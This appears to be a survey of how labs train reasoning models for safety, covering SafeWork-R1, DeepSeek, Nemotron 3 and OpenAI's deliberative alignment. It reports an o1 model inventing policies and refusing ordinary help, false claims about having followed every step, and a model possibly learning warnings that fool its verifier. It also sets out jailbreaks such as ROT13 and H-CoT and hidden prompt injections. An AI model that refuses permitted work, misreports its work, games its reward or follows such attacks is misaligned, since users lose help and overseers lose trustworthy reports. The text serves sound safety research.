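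The value verifier is ten times larger and classifies answers as good or bad in scenarios where values conflict. Its score is the probability it gives to the word "good". In the training data, an answer to a malicious prompt is labeled good only if it also steers the conversation somewhere constructive, so a bare refusal should get a low score.

The lab trained the knowledge verifier to prefer correct, confident answers to all others, including correct answers that the model had probably guessed. To judge confidence, the lab sampled several answers to each question and treated inconsistency among them as a sign of low confidence.

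Each answer in the second stage gets a weighted sum of four rewards:

Total reward = w₁ R_visual + w₂ R_helpful + w₃ R_format + w₄ R_task

R_visual rewards attention to the relevant parts of an image, and R_format rewards a separate chain of thought. R_task penalizes harmful content and rewards accuracy and good values. The lab weighted the rewards so that none would dominate, but it did not publish the weights.

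Simply adding helpfulness and safety rewards can give a refusal the same total as instructions for stealing wallets. SafeWork-R1's helpfulness reward is meant to avoid this by scoring "risk-aware" responses higher when the prompt is dangerous, so that the careful answer does better on both rewards. The paper gives no formula for the helpfulness reward, so it is hard to tell how reliably this works.

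The lab also replaced GRPO in this stage with its own algorithm, CPGD, in which the advantage is simply the reward minus the average reward:

A = R − mean(R)

Leaving out the division by the standard deviation avoids magnifying noise in the safety scores, but it makes the updates depend on the size of the rewards. Multiplying every safety reward by ten would make the safety updates ten times stronger (before the algorithm's limit on large changes), so the description omits important information by not giving the weights. In the third stage, the lab used standard GRPO for safety and value prompts, which presumably restored the division for the noisiest scores.

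The fourth stage balances its objectives in a more sophisticated way. The lab wanted accurate answers and reliable statements of confidence, and found that hand-set weights usually made training unstable. It therefore let the weight on reliability, λ, adjust itself after each update:

λ_new = λ_old × exp(β(0.9 − U))

U is the current reliability and β sets the speed of adjustment. The weight on reliability grows when reliability is below the target of 0.9 and shrinks when it is above. The same method could hold safety at a chosen level while the model improves at mathematics, but the lab did not use it for that.

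### SafeWork-R1 against its base model

SafeWork-R1 did much better than Qwen2.5-VL-72B on safety, and better on most general benchmarks:

| Benchmark (higher is better) | Qwen2.5-VL-72B | SafeWork-R1 |
|---|---|---|
| MM-SafetyBench (harmful requests with images) | 70.4 | 92.0 |
| MSSBench (requests that an image can make dangerous) | 53.8 | 74.8 |
| SIUO (harmless text and image, dangerous together) | 38.2 | 90.5 |
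| XSTest, harmless half | 91.2 | 99.2 |
| FLAMES (values, in Chinese) | 39.1 | 65.3 |
| OlympiadBench (competition problems) | 40.4 | 59.9 |
| GPQA Diamond | 50.5 | 59.6 |
| GAOKAO-MM (Chinese entrance exam) | 73.1 | 78.2 |
| MMMU (expert questions with images) | 67.2 | 70.9 |
| MathVista (visual mathematics) | 74.8 | 76.1 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 86.3 | 74.9 |

The average of the first four rows rises by 25.8 points, so the abstract's figure of 46.54% is presumably a relative improvement. The XSTest score shows that the model did not become safer by refusing everything that looks dangerous. But XSTest may be too easy to reveal subtler over-refusal, since every model the lab tested accepted more than 91% of its prompts.

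The IFEval score fell by 11.4 points, which the paper describes as no significant drop. That description is hard to accept, because the fall is larger than four of the five gains on reasoning benchmarks. Safety training could have caused the fall, but so could long reasoning or the format reward.

The gains in reasoning do not rule out a safety tax either. Qwen2.5-VL-72B was an ordinary chat model, so training it to reason at length would probably have raised its score on competition problems by a lot. The safety reward could have reduced that gain by a few points without anyone noticing.

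A better comparison is in the appendix. The lab applied its second and third stages to the 70-billion-parameter Llama model that DeepSeek had fine-tuned on R1's training examples, so the starting point was already a reasoning model:

| Benchmark | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| HarmBench, harmful responses | 21.8 | 0.5 |
| StrongReject, harmful responses | 62.0 | 0.2 |
| XSTest, harmless requests accepted | 96.8 | 98.0 |
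| AIME 2024 | 67.1 | 74.2 |
| LiveCodeBench | 41.9 | 50.5 |
| GPQA Diamond | 59.1 | 58.1 |
| MATH-500 | 93.2 | 91.8 |

Harmful responses almost disappeared, and the changes in reasoning were mostly positive. This is good evidence that a developer can make a reasoning model much safer without a large net loss in reasoning. It does not show how the safety reward alone affected reasoning, because both stages also trained general ability. The small drops on GPQA and MATH-500 might be due to the safety reward or to noise.

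The lab tested only one part of the training by leaving it out, the preference for short reasoning. In the third stage, the lab sorts the answers to each general question by length, then slightly raises the advantage of the shorter half and lowers that of the longer half. If every answer earns a reward of 1, the adjustment is 0.025 in each direction. Models trained with this preference scored higher on safety and values than models trained without it. The lab suggests that shorter output leaves fewer chances to go wrong, which fits the finding that R1's reasoning was less safe than its answers. The experiment doesn't show what effect the safety reward had.

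### When the reward model is also the judge

Under jailbreak attacks spread over several turns of conversation, SafeWork-R1 gave harmless responses 90.2% of the time, compared with 60.6% for its base model and 81.0% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Under single-prompt attacks, it was about level with Claude at 95%.

But the lab judged these responses with the same safety verifier that had supplied rewards during training, so any verifier errors the model had learned to exploit would also raise its test score. The lab also read some of the conversations and found that SafeWork-R1 adds more warnings than other models, and that when its answers contained harmful material, the verifier's scores did not reflect it. "Safe with warning" is one of the categories the verifier learned, so training may have taught the model to add warnings that make dangerous answers look acceptable to the verifier. The paper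 describes this as a limitation of the evaluation and doesn't discuss whether training may have caused it.

The Shanghai lab used a 7-billion-parameter verifier to train a model ten times that size, which adds to the worry. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), from NVIDIA, reports that as models grow, they increasingly exploit weaknesses in their reward models, particularly when the reward model is smaller or less capable. NVIDIA responded by building a much larger reward model for chat.

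Other judges scored XSTest (GPT-4o) and FLAMES (its own scoring model), so the improvements on those tests are easier to trust.

After training, the verifier scored the model's ordinary samples at 77.1 on 1,000 of the lab's own safety prompts. The lab raised this to 93.8 by generating four possible continuations at each step and keeping the one that a set of value models scored highest. As with DeepSeek's filter, someone who downloads the weights can leave this step out.

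### DeepSeek-V3.2 and its merged stage

DeepSeek changed its approach considerably after R1, and for *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) it first trained separate specialist models with large amounts of reinforcement learning. The six specialist domains were mathematics, programming, logic and three kinds of agent work. Training also covered writing and general questions, but the list of domains does not include safety. The specialists then generated training examples for a single model.

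After fine-tuning on those examples, the model went through one stage of reinforcement learning that merged reasoning, agent and "human alignment" training. DeepSeek says this balances the domains and avoids the forgetting that is common when stages follow one another, but it published no comparison with a staged run to support this claim. The report's ablations test other questions, such as whether synthetic tasks make better agents.

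DeepSeek merged alignment into its main training stage, and again mixed its rewards across prompts. Reasoning and agent tasks earn a rule-based reward for the outcome, with a length penalty and a reward for consistent language. For general tasks, a language model grades each answer against a rubric written for that prompt. Some rubrics may well cover safety, but DeepSeek does not say so in its report. It names no safety reward and gives no safety results, and its benchmarks cover knowledge, mathematics, code, search and tool use. Readers therefore cannot tell whether the alignment included refusing harmful requests.

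The stage lasted thousands of steps, which is surprising given that R1 used its reward models for only 400. The report does not explain how the grader for general tasks withstood reward hacking for so long, though the rubrics may have helped.

Two technical changes affect how the tasks share a run. V3.2 calculates the advantage as the reward minus the group's mean, so DeepSeek, like the Shanghai lab, no longer divides by the standard deviation. DeepSeek also found that different domains need different penalties for drifting from an earlier copy of the model, and that mathematics often did better with a weak penalty or none. In a merged stage, a developer could therefore use a strong penalty on safety prompts to preserve earlier behaviour and a weaker one on mathematics.

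DeepSeek also released an experimental version, V3.2-Speciale, whose reinforcement learning used only reasoning data. At first glance, comparing the two versions seems to give the cost of including everything else:

| Benchmark (thousands of tokens per answer) | V3.2 | V3.2-Speciale |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | 93.1 (16) | 96.0 (23) |
| HMMT, February 2025 (university-run maths contest) | 92.5 (19) | 99.2 (27) |
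| GPQA Diamond | 82.4 (7) | 85.7 (16) |
| LiveCodeBench | 83.3 (16) | 88.7 (27) |
| Codeforces rating | 2386 (42) | 2701 (77) |

Speciale scores higher in every comparison, but it also generates far more text. DeepSeek weakened the length penalty for Speciale and added training on mathematical proofs, and it says the length limit reduces the ordinary V3.2's performance. The gap is therefore a poor estimate of how much alignment training reduces performance, and DeepSeek does not present it as one. DeepSeek's report does not cover how safe Speciale is, which would have been useful to know because the model was trained without the alignment data.

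### Safety environments in Nemotron 3

NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 reports contain more detail about safety. Nemotron 3 is a family of open-weight models called, from smallest to largest, Nano, Super and Ultra. NVIDIA includes safety among its reinforcement learning environments, each of which is a set of tasks and a way to score them.

For Nano, NVIDIA used the safety data to train a reward model. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) describes pairs of responses in which the rejected one is either an unsafe answer or an unnecessary refusal of a harmless prompt. NVIDIA produced the unsafe answers partly with jailbreaks and the refusals with special prompts. Training on both kinds of failure should keep the reward model from favoring refusal regardless of the prompt.

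Super has 120 billion parameters and uses 12 billion of them for each token. According to *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026), its main stage of reinforcement learning combined 21 environments, including mathematics, code, science, chat and tool use. Two of the environments were for safety, one aimed at reducing over-refusal and the other at making the model resist jailbreaks.

To find hard enough jailbreaks, NVIDIA used an automated attacker that rewrites a prompt repeatedly until the target model complies. NVIDIA ran it against an early version of Super that had only had fine-tuning, and kept the rewrites that often succeeded. It also dropped prompts that the fine-tuned model always answered correctly. Because the attacks were developed against that fixed version, they did not get harder as the model improved.

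The description of the environments omits safety's share of the mixture and how NVIDIA scored the answers. Each step used 256 prompts with 16 answers each. If all the environments had equal shares, about 24 of those prompts would have concerned safety, but the shares were probably unequal.

Of the developers here, NVIDIA makes the strongest claim for mixing. It reports that training on all the environments at once gave stable gains, while training on a single one caused "severe regressions" on other benchmarks. If this is true of the safety environments, a short phase of safety training alone would be a bad idea. But NVIDIA gives no figures for this and does not name the environments it tried.

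NVIDIA did not fully follow its own advice either. After the mixed stage, it trained Super on software engineering in a separate stage, because those tasks are slow and would have delayed the others. A final stage used a reward model that follows written principles, some about safety. Given NVIDIA's account of regressions, the software stage could have weakened the model's safety and the final stage could have repaired it. The main results table has no safety benchmark that would show whether either happened.

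### From one mixed stage to specialist teachers

Ultra has 550 billion parameters and went through a similar mixed stage, again with safety included. Before that, NVIDIA fine-tuned it on about 135,000 safety examples, a third of them in English and the rest translated into six other languages. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* gives scores before and after the mixed stage, which few developers do:

| Benchmark | After fine-tuning | After the mixed stage | Final model |
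|---|---|---|---|
| LiveCodeBench | 85.5 | 87.4 | 89.0 |
| IMOAnswerBench (olympiad mathematics) | 85.1 | 84.5 | 88.6 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 19.7 | 25.6 | 26.7 |
| Terminal Bench 2.0 (computer tasks) | 34.5 | 44.5 | 54.0 |

Mathematics scores barely changed in the mixed stage and the other scores rose, so including safety did not cause a large net loss. The table does not show how safety changed.

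NVIDIA found, however, that as it added environments to the mix, each one supplied a smaller share of the examples in a batch, which weakened the signal for every domain and made the domains harder to balance. This could be a particular problem for safety, which a developer can easily neglect while watching other benchmarks.

The remedy was to train more than ten specialist teachers and pass their skills on to the main model by on-policy distillation. The main model, or student, writes an answer, and the teacher for that kind of prompt scores every token:

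A = log(teacher's probability) − log(student's probability)

If the student gave a token a probability of 0.25 and the teacher gives it 0.5, the advantage is about +0.69, and training makes the token more likely. If the teacher gives it only 0.05, the advantage is about −1.61. Unlike GRPO, this method scores each token separately, so it can make unsafe reasoning less likely and still make the refusal that follows more likely, provided that the teacher's own reasoning is safe.

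None of the teachers specializes in ordinary harmful requests. In areas without a specialized teacher, a copy of the student from the end of the mixed stage serves as the teacher. Distillation may therefore preserve what the student learned about these requests in the mixed stage but not improve it.

Other recent runs have kept parts of this design. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) describes a stage that trains with both answer checks and reward models, sending each answer to the right scorer. The stage is preparation for specialist teachers. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes reinforcement learning and on-policy distillation after fine-tuning. DeepSeek attributes essentially all of the gains to larger, more varied and more verifiable tasks, and none to new algorithms.

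Most safety training does not fit that formula, because a harmful request has no answer key. NVIDIA found an exception in prompt injection. Its agentic safety teacher trains on office tasks in which a document, such as a résumé or a support ticket, contains a hidden instruction to misuse a tool, for example by changing a record or sending data to an outsider. NVIDIA had Super rewrite each instruction until Nano followed it, and kept only the attacks that worked.

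A simple program can then check whether the agent called the attacker's chosen tool with the attacker's chosen inputs. The reward is strictly verifiable, with no reward model to fool. But the check is narrow, and an agent that obeys the attacker but gets an input slightly wrong still passes. An agent that does nothing passes too, so training must also reward finishing the user's task.

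## OpenAI's o-series and deliberation over a written policy

DeepSeek and the Shanghai lab put their safety standards into reward models, so the model in training never saw the written guidelines and could learn them only from its scores. For its o-series, a line of reasoning models that began with o1 in 2024, OpenAI instead used a method called deliberative alignment. The method, introduced in OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024), teaches a model the text of the company's safety policies and trains it to reason over that text before it answers.

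In *Deliberative Alignment*, Guan, Joglekar and colleagues (2024) trace many failures of earlier models to two limits in their safety training. The models had to answer immediately, even when a request was hard to judge, and they had to work out the rules from labeled examples, which takes a lot of data and leaves a model unprepared for unfamiliar requests. Anthropic's earlier method, Constitutional AI, also starts from written principles, but it uses them only to label training data, so the model never learns their text.

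### From a written policy to a trained model

OpenAI calls the written policy a safety specification. There is one for each category of request, such as privacy or illicit wrongdoing, and it sets out which responses are acceptable. Training has five steps:

1. OpenAI trains a reasoning model to be helpful, without any safety data.
2. It gives this model prompts that raise safety questions, each with the specification for its category. The model writes a chain of thought that refers to the specification, followed by an answer.
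3. A judge, which is another language model with access to the specification, scores the responses, and OpenAI discards the poor ones.
4. OpenAI deletes the specification from the prompts and fine-tunes the model on the remaining examples.
5. In reinforcement learning, the model responds to safety prompts without the specification. The same judge, which still has it, supplies a reward.

The reasoning in each example refers to rules in the specification, which has been deleted from the prompt, so the model can reproduce that reasoning only if it has learned the rules in its weights. For the wallet request, the specification might prohibit instructions for theft but allow general advice on preventing it. After fine-tuning, the model can recall that distinction without seeing it in the prompt. A developer could instead put the policies into every prompt, but Pathmanathan and Huang (2026) point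 out in *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* that this slows responses and that the model may still overlook the relevant rule.

People write the specifications but no example answers or reasoning. BlueDot's introductory explanation, *Deliberative alignment*, compares the last step to training on human feedback, with another AI replacing the human raters. Guan and colleagues see this as an advantage because fewer people will be qualified to label responses as models improve. But the AI rater is still a language model, so reward hacking remains a risk.

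### A request in code

OpenAI's announcement includes part of o1's reasoning about a jailbreak in which a user asks how to take payments that the police cannot trace. The user writes the question in ROT13, a cipher that moves each letter 13 places along the alphabet, and tells the model to answer in plain text without printing the decoded question.

In its chain of thought, o1 decodes the question and notes that the user wants to avoid detection. It reasons that the user's business might be legal, but that helping someone hide from the police would facilitate wrongdoing, which the policy prohibits. It also interprets the instruction about plain text as an attempt to trick it. It then answers with a one-sentence refusal.

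A model that had only learned to recognise typical harmful prompts could easily miss this one, because the coded text shares no words with them. A model that reasons can decode the text and then apply the policy to it. OpenAI chose the example, so it illustrates the method but does not show how often the method works.

A disadvantage of working from memory is that a model can remember rules that do not exist. For the o1 system card, its safety report on the model, OpenAI (2024) used GPT-4o to look for deception in about 102,000 responses from o1-preview, an early version of o1. GPT-4o flagged 180, including 91 in which the model had invented a policy and then withheld information to comply with it. In one example, the model refused to help a user with a study plan for a university application because it judged this to be a form of academic cheating. The rate is low, about one response in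 1,100, but GPT-4o was looking for deception and may have missed other invented rules.

### o1 compared with GPT-4o

The system card compares the o1 models with GPT-4o, which answers without a long chain of thought. The figures are percentages, and higher is better:

| Test | GPT-4o | o1-preview | o1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard safety prompts, safe responses | 99.0 | 99.5 | 100 |
| Challenging safety prompts, safe responses | 71.3 | 93.4 | 92.0 |
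| Toxic conversations from WildChat, safe responses | 94.5 | 97.1 | 98.0 |
| XSTest, harmless requests answered | 92.4 | 97.6 | 94.0 |
| Prompts with images, safe responses | 99 | – | 96 |
| Harmless prompts with images, answered | 48 | – | 96 |

On the challenging prompts, the unsafe-response rate fell from 28.7% for GPT-4o to 8.0% for o1. Over-refusal on XSTest also fell, from 7.6% to 6.0%. OpenAI calls this a Pareto improvement, meaning that o1 got better on one measure without getting worse on the other. The image results were not a Pareto improvement, because o1 answered twice as many of the harmless prompts as GPT-4o but its unsafe-response rate rose from 1% to 4%.

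One of OpenAI's four jailbreak tests was StrongREJECT, a benchmark that combines harmful requests with attacks from the research literature. Its metric, goodness@0.1, scores a model only on the 10% of attacks that work best on each request. With 20 attacks, a model that resists 18 can still score zero. OpenAI reports that the o1 models did significantly better than GPT-4o overall on the four tests, especially on StrongREJECT. Astral Codex Ten's *Deliberative Alignment, And The Spec* is more critical. It puts o1 at about 95% on OpenAI's benchmark graph and comments that the method has not fully solved even refusals in ordinary chat.

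The comparison does not isolate the effect of deliberative alignment, because the two models also differ in training data and reasoning ability, and o1 inherited older safety measures, including training to refuse harmful requests. An automatic grader judged the responses by OpenAI's own policy. This is a fair test of whether o1 learned that policy, but it is less fair to the Claude and Gemini models in the announcement, whose developers trained them on other policies.

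The first step of OpenAI's method produces a reasoning model with no safety training, so OpenAI could measure the safety tax by comparing that model with the finished one. The announcement reports only safety results, so it gives no evidence about whether the method reduced o1's reasoning ability.

### What fine-tuning and reinforcement learning each add

In ablations, Guan and colleagues removed the safety data from either the fine-tuning or the reinforcement learning. They concluded that fine-tuning gives the model a strong starting point for safe reasoning and that reinforcement learning then refines it.

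The system card allows a rough check on this. According to Halstead and Westover's post about deception in the o-series, OpenAI left the reinforcement learning stage of deliberative alignment out of o1-preview's training. If so, that stage made little difference on ordinary harmful requests, because o1-preview and o1 score within four points of each other on every text test in the table, and each scores higher on two. The two models probably differ in other ways too, and the table doesn't include jailbreak tests, where reinforcement learning may matter more.

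In experiments on open models, reinforcement learning improved safety more than fine-tuning did. *Internalizing Safety Understanding in Large Reasoning Models via Verification* (2026) found that plain GRPO made a reasoning model safer than several fine-tuning methods designed for safety. Doing some safety fine-tuning before GRPO made the model safer still, which supports OpenAI's use of both stages. *Beyond SFT* also found that models trained with reinforcement learning were safer and reasoned better than models fine-tuned on safety reasoning examples.

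Guan and colleagues also tested whether the policy carries over to situations outside the safety training, using encoded prompts and prompts in foreign languages. They report strong generalization. This is plausible, because a model that can already read French or decode a cipher needs to learn the rule only once. If the result holds for other models, developers such as NVIDIA may not need to translate as many of their safety examples.

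Attackers can also adapt to the method. Soon after the announcement, Zvi Mowshowitz noted in *On Deliberative Alignment* that the jailbreaks in OpenAI's tests dated from before models deliberated, and he expected new ones to target the chain of thought. Researchers have since built such attacks, including H-CoT, which hijacks a model by supplying reasoning that already leads towards compliance. In the comparison in *Internalizing Safety Understanding in Large Reasoning Models via Verification*, only the paper's own method, followed by reinforcement learning, gave any defence against H-CoT.

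### More time to think

A model that reasons over a policy might apply it better with more time to think, and OpenAI's tests partly support this. *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (2025), another OpenAI paper, notes that larger models have not become much harder to attack. Developers train against known attacks, but attackers find new ones. OpenAI let o1-preview and the smaller o1-mini think for longer while under attack. In many cases the attack's success rate fell towards zero, although OpenAI had not trained the models against those attacks.

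In the first of two kinds of exception, attacks succeeded more often as thinking time increased, then less often. OpenAI's *Trading inference-time compute for adversarial robustness* explains this with an attack that tells the model to give the correct answer to a maths problem plus one. The attack fails if the model thinks too briefly to solve the problem. With a little more time, the model can do what the attacker wants, and with more still, it resists.

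The other exception, which is more important for safety, is that more thinking did not reduce the success rate of one of the attacks on StrongREJECT. Extra time probably helps most when a careful look would show the model that the request violates the policy, and less when the policy does not clearly settle the case, because the model can reason at length and still reach the wrong conclusion.

*From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) describes how o3, a later model in the series, answered two requests for the specifications of a circuit that ignites pyrotechnics. It gave full details when the request read like an engineering exercise, but refused a blunter request for the same information, citing the policy on weapons in its reasoning. OpenAI had trained o3 to decide whether to comply mainly from the user's apparent intent, which the first request did not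 reveal. The company later changed the reward for GPT-5 to focus on the content of the answer.

Thinking time also costs money. Mowshowitz observes that o1's safety improves somewhat as computation increases on a logarithmic scale, so each further gain requires several times as much computation as the last.

### Whether the judge should read the reasoning

DeepSeek's safety reward model scored R1's chain of thought as well as its answer. OpenAI's judge also evaluates the reasoning when OpenAI selects examples for fine-tuning, because those examples are meant to teach good reasoning about the policy. During reinforcement learning, however, the judge is not given the chain of thought. Astral Codex Ten describes the method this way, as do Halstead and Westover, and Yuan and colleagues state that the reward models in GPT-5's version score only the prompt and the final response.

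A model whose reasoning affects its reward may learn to hide its intentions instead of changing them. OpenAI therefore recommends against strong training pressure on chains of thought, in a passage quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *The Most Forbidden Technique*. *Can you just train models not to scheme?*, a talk about using the same method on agents, gives this risk as the reason for rewarding only what the agent does.

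OpenAI limits the training pressure on the model's reasoning but does not remove it, because fine-tuning has already taught the model what approved reasoning looks like. Reinforcement learning also strengthens whatever reasoning leads to a well-scored answer.

The main argument for scoring the reasoning is that users may be able to read it, as they can with R1. Wang, Tang and colleagues warn in *More Thinking, Less Talking* that visible safety reasoning can also show attackers how the model decides. ChatGPT shows users only a summary of o1's chain of thought, so OpenAI can check the summary separately without scoring the chain of thought itself.

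Halstead and Westover describe a weakness of judges that cannot see the reasoning. They asked o3-mini to work through every step of a program that factors a seven-digit number, and then to state whether it had skipped any. The model's reasoning showed that it had made a few checks and guessed, but it told the user that it had followed every step. A judge that reads only the answer cannot detect this, so a false assurance could receive a higher reward than an honest admission.

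To test the idea, they compared o1-preview with o1 on five versions of the prompt, running each version about 30 times per model. By the counts in their table, o1-preview gave a false assurance in 61 of 151 runs and admitted skipping steps in 60. For o1, the numbers were 123 false assurances and 3 admissions in 150 runs. (The text of the post gives much lower rates, 6.7% and 27%, which do not match the table.)

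The difference is large, and it fits Halstead and Westover's explanation that the reinforcement learning stage rewarded dishonesty about the model's reasoning. But o1 may also have had more capability training, as they acknowledge, and that could have had the same effect. They also suggest another explanation, that because OpenAI's general rules for its models treated honesty as a default that a user's instructions could override, the model may have taken a request to check thousands of factors by hand as an invitation to pretend.

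A developer can read the reasoning without using it in the reward. OpenAI did this when it had GPT-4o look for deception in o1-preview's responses. Besides the invented policies, GPT-4o found 43 cases in which o1-preview made up information and its reasoning suggested that the information was false, mostly when users asked for references it could not look up. Developers can respond to such cases by changing the training tasks or the specification. This seems better than penalizing the reasoning directly, though it is slower and depends on the reasoning accurately reflecting how the model reached its answer.

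### Objections to the method

Some critics object to the order of training, in which OpenAI first builds a capable model with no safety training and then uses that model to help with its own safety training. Mowshowitz adds that the model might try to protect preferences it acquired during the first stage, if it were aware enough of its situation to know that training could change them.

OpenAI has a practical reason for this order, since a model must be able to reason well before it can write useful reasoning about a policy. Putting safety first would not avoid the problem, because much of a model's ability comes from pretraining. Mowshowitz himself was unsure whether o3 was capable enough for resistance to be a practical worry, though it could become one with stronger models. OpenAI later found that o3 and newer models reasoned more about grading and oversight as reinforcement learning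 for capability continued.

Another objection is that the model writes the reasoning it later learns from and another model grades the result, with no person correcting either model during training. Mowshowitz fears that any mistake in the starting conditions would grow and become more entrenched.

Astral Codex Ten explains this training with a story about the occultist Aleister Crowley, who tried to stop using the word "I" by punishing himself each time he said it. This worked because Crowley could already tell when he had said the word and only had to change his behaviour. Similarly, a model that can do university mathematics can understand a written rule and judge whether an answer breaks it, so training only has to make the model act on that judgment.

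The answer is convincing for clear rules. But if a rule is vague, the model and the judge may misread it in the same way, and their agreement would look like success. People also evaluate the finished model, and the written specification gives them something definite to compare it with. Mowshowitz accepts that this helps but expects it to catch roughly the same problems older methods caught.

His deepest objection is that following rules is different from having good values. A model can know all the rules and still follow them in ways their authors would not want. He writes that it would scare him if deliberative alignment were OpenAI's main strategy for aligning much more capable models. Readers of his essay give examples of what rules leave out. One asks what a model should do when an action has only a small chance of causing a forbidden result, or when every available action breaks some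 rule. Another describes machine operators who must sometimes exceed the written limits in an emergency, relying on knowledge that no manual contains.

Guan and colleagues argue that aligning models with today's policies builds the skills to align them with any future policy. Astral Codex Ten points out that a specification could tell the model to act as ethically as it can in hard cases, or to imagine how a jury of ordinary citizens would decide. The method would then teach something closer to values than to a list of prohibitions, and the hard question would be who gets to write the specification.

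This answers the complaint about narrow rules better than it answers Mowshowitz's concern about how a model follows them. A model could cite an excellent specification and still pursue something else. Guan and colleagues accept that more capable models might develop goals their developers did not intend. This concern is weaker for harmful requests in a chat, where a written policy covers most of what a developer wants, and Mowshowitz agrees that the method works well there. Apollo Research has since studied the method on a harder problem, training models not to take covert actions.

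### Open replications

OpenAI did not release o1's weights, so outside researchers have tried the method on smaller open models. In *Reasoning over Precedents Alongside Statutes*, Jin, Wu and colleagues (2026) asked whether detailed rules are the best material for a model to reason over. They suspected a model might do better with example cases, much as a court uses precedents alongside statutes. For instance, a rule against helping with cyberattacks would lead a model to refuse to help a teacher whose students will attack a practice website. An example case could show why that request is acceptable.

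They first put the policy in the prompt, without any training. Long rules made two ordinary chat models from Meta easier to jailbreak. With an automated attack called PAIR, the success rate rose from 44.4% to 78.3% against the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, and from 33.6% to 58.5% against the 70-billion-parameter version. Against Deepthought, an 8-billion-parameter reasoning model, it fell from 84.0% to 55.8%. This difference gives some support to OpenAI's decision to teach reasoning first. All three models answered harmless requests less helpfully. One possible reason is that long rules make a model treat innocent words as signs of danger, such as "eliminate" in a question about eliminating jobs at a company.

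Jin and colleagues then fine-tuned the two smaller models on 500 harmful requests, using different kinds of response. The table gives attack success rates under PAIR and under PAP, an attack that uses persuasion (lower is safer):

| Fine-tuning | Llama 3 8B, PAIR | Llama 3 8B, PAP | Deepthought, PAIR | Deepthought, PAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44.4% | 19.4% | 84.0% | 48.7% |
| Stock refusals | 37.1% | 9.0% | 51.4% | 6.1% |
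| Reasoning over detailed rules | 38.0% | 15.0% | 79.9% | 39.7% |
| Reasoning over a short rule and cases | 30.5% | 12.2% | 78.6% | 31.1% |

Cases did better than detailed rules in every column, though by barely more than a point for Deepthought under PAIR. Stock refusals did better than either kind of reasoning in three of the four columns, but they made the models much less helpful on harmless requests. Reasoning therefore helped here mostly by preserving helpfulness.

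The result may not apply to a model like o1. OpenAI's method includes reinforcement learning, which this comparison left out, and a stronger model may cope better with long policies. The cases also came with a much shorter set of rules, which could explain part of their advantage.

Jin and colleagues then added reinforcement learning with example cases. They report fewer successful attacks and less over-refusal, with general ability preserved on benchmarks such as GSM8K, a set of school-level maths problems. GSM8K is easy for a reasoning model, so it could miss a loss of ability on harder problems caused by safety training. They also reward the quality of the reasoning, which OpenAI avoids doing.

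Pathmanathan and Huang studied what remains of a model's earlier behaviour after deliberative alignment. They used seven reasoning models as teachers and six ordinary chat models as students, with between 0.5 and 14 billion parameters. Each teacher wrote reasoning based on a safety policy, and each student learned to imitate that reasoning. This setup is harder than OpenAI's, because o1 learned from reasoning written by a model of its own kind.

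Larger teachers gave safer answers but did not reliably produce safer students. The students were also inconsistent. When Pathmanathan and Huang sampled eight responses to each harmful request, they found many requests that a student had answered unsafely the first time but safely more than half the time overall.

To find out where the unsafe answers came from, they compared each student with the same model before safety training. They fed a response to both versions and took the list of internal activations, h, that each produced at the last token. The similarity of the two lists is

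similarity = (h_after · h_before) / (‖h_after‖ ‖h_before‖)

The similarity is 1 when the lists point in the same direction and lower when training has made their directions differ. Unsafe responses tended to have higher similarity, so the student was processing them much as it had before training. Pathmanathan and Huang conclude that unsafe behaviour from the original model remains after the student has learned to reason about safety.

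The student writes eight responses, and a program keeps the one with the lowest similarity. Averaged over all teacher-student pairs, this reduced attack success on three jailbreak tests, by 28.2% on DAN, 31.3% on WildJailbreak and 35.4% on StrongREJECT. After a further stage of GRPO, the reductions were 21.9%, 35.3% and 48.0%, so reinforcement learning had not removed the inconsistency.

The similarity may also be partly a matter of style, which would be less worrying. Refusals that discuss a policy are a new kind of text for the student, while compliant answers resemble what it wrote before. The selection method would still work in that case, but its success would be weaker evidence that training had left the old behaviour in place. Choosing responses this way after fine-tuning also lowered scores by 7.6% on GSM8K and 11.4% on MMLU, a test of general knowledge.

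The training itself could do far more harm. The largest student, with 14 billion parameters, lost between 48% and 57% of its general performance after learning from a teacher with only 1.5 billion, while students of larger teachers lost less. Much of the loss therefore seems to come from imitating a weak model's reasoning. OpenAI should avoid that part of the loss because its models learn from their own reasoning.

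## Rule-based safety rewards and GPT-5's safe completions

In deliberative alignment, the judge reads a whole safety specification and gives each response a single score. Earlier in 2024, *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (Mu, Helyar et al., 2024) had described an OpenAI method that splits the policy into small statements and grades each one separately. OpenAI developed it for ordinary chat models, mainly because human safety labels had caused problems.

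Annotators given vague instructions rely on their own habits. When OpenAI asked people to rank responses about self-harm, some preferred responses that gave a US suicide hotline number, which doesn't help users in other countries. Correcting such habits requires collecting new labels. Constitutional AI needs fewer labels, but a principle such as choosing the less harmful response doesn't specify what counts as harmful, so that depends on the model.

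### Small statements and fitted weights

Mu and colleagues call the small statements propositions. Each is true or false of a response, for example that it contains a short apology, that it criticizes the user, or that it provides at least part of what the user requested. A language model, the grader, answers yes or no to each proposition, and the probability it gives to "yes" is called φ. The method uses about 20 such numbers per response, some of which combine several propositions.

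OpenAI's policy determines which propositions should be true of a response. It sorts requests into those the model should answer, those it should refuse briefly, and those that need a gentler refusal, such as requests for methods of self-harm. When a user asks for help stealing wallets, the best response is a short apology and a plain refusal. A refusal that lectures the user ranks lower, and a response that gives instructions ranks lowest.

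The rule-based part of the reward is a weighted sum of these numbers, which OpenAI adds to the score from a reward model trained only on helpfulness:

R_total = R_helpful + w₁φ₁ + w₂φ₂ + … + w_Nφ_N

To find the weights, OpenAI had a model write four responses of known quality to each of about 6,700 prompts. For a request that calls for a refusal, these were one ideal refusal, two flawed ones, and one response with the forbidden content. The weights minimize the following loss, averaged over pairs of responses to the same prompt:

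loss = max(0, 1 + R_total(worse) − R_total(better))

The loss is zero once the better response leads by at least one point. If the helpfulness model scores instructions for stealing wallets at 3 and the ideal refusal at 1, the rule-based part must favor the refusal by at least 3 points for the loss to be zero. With so few weights, fitting takes a couple of minutes on a laptop, so changing the policy costs much less than a new round of human labels.

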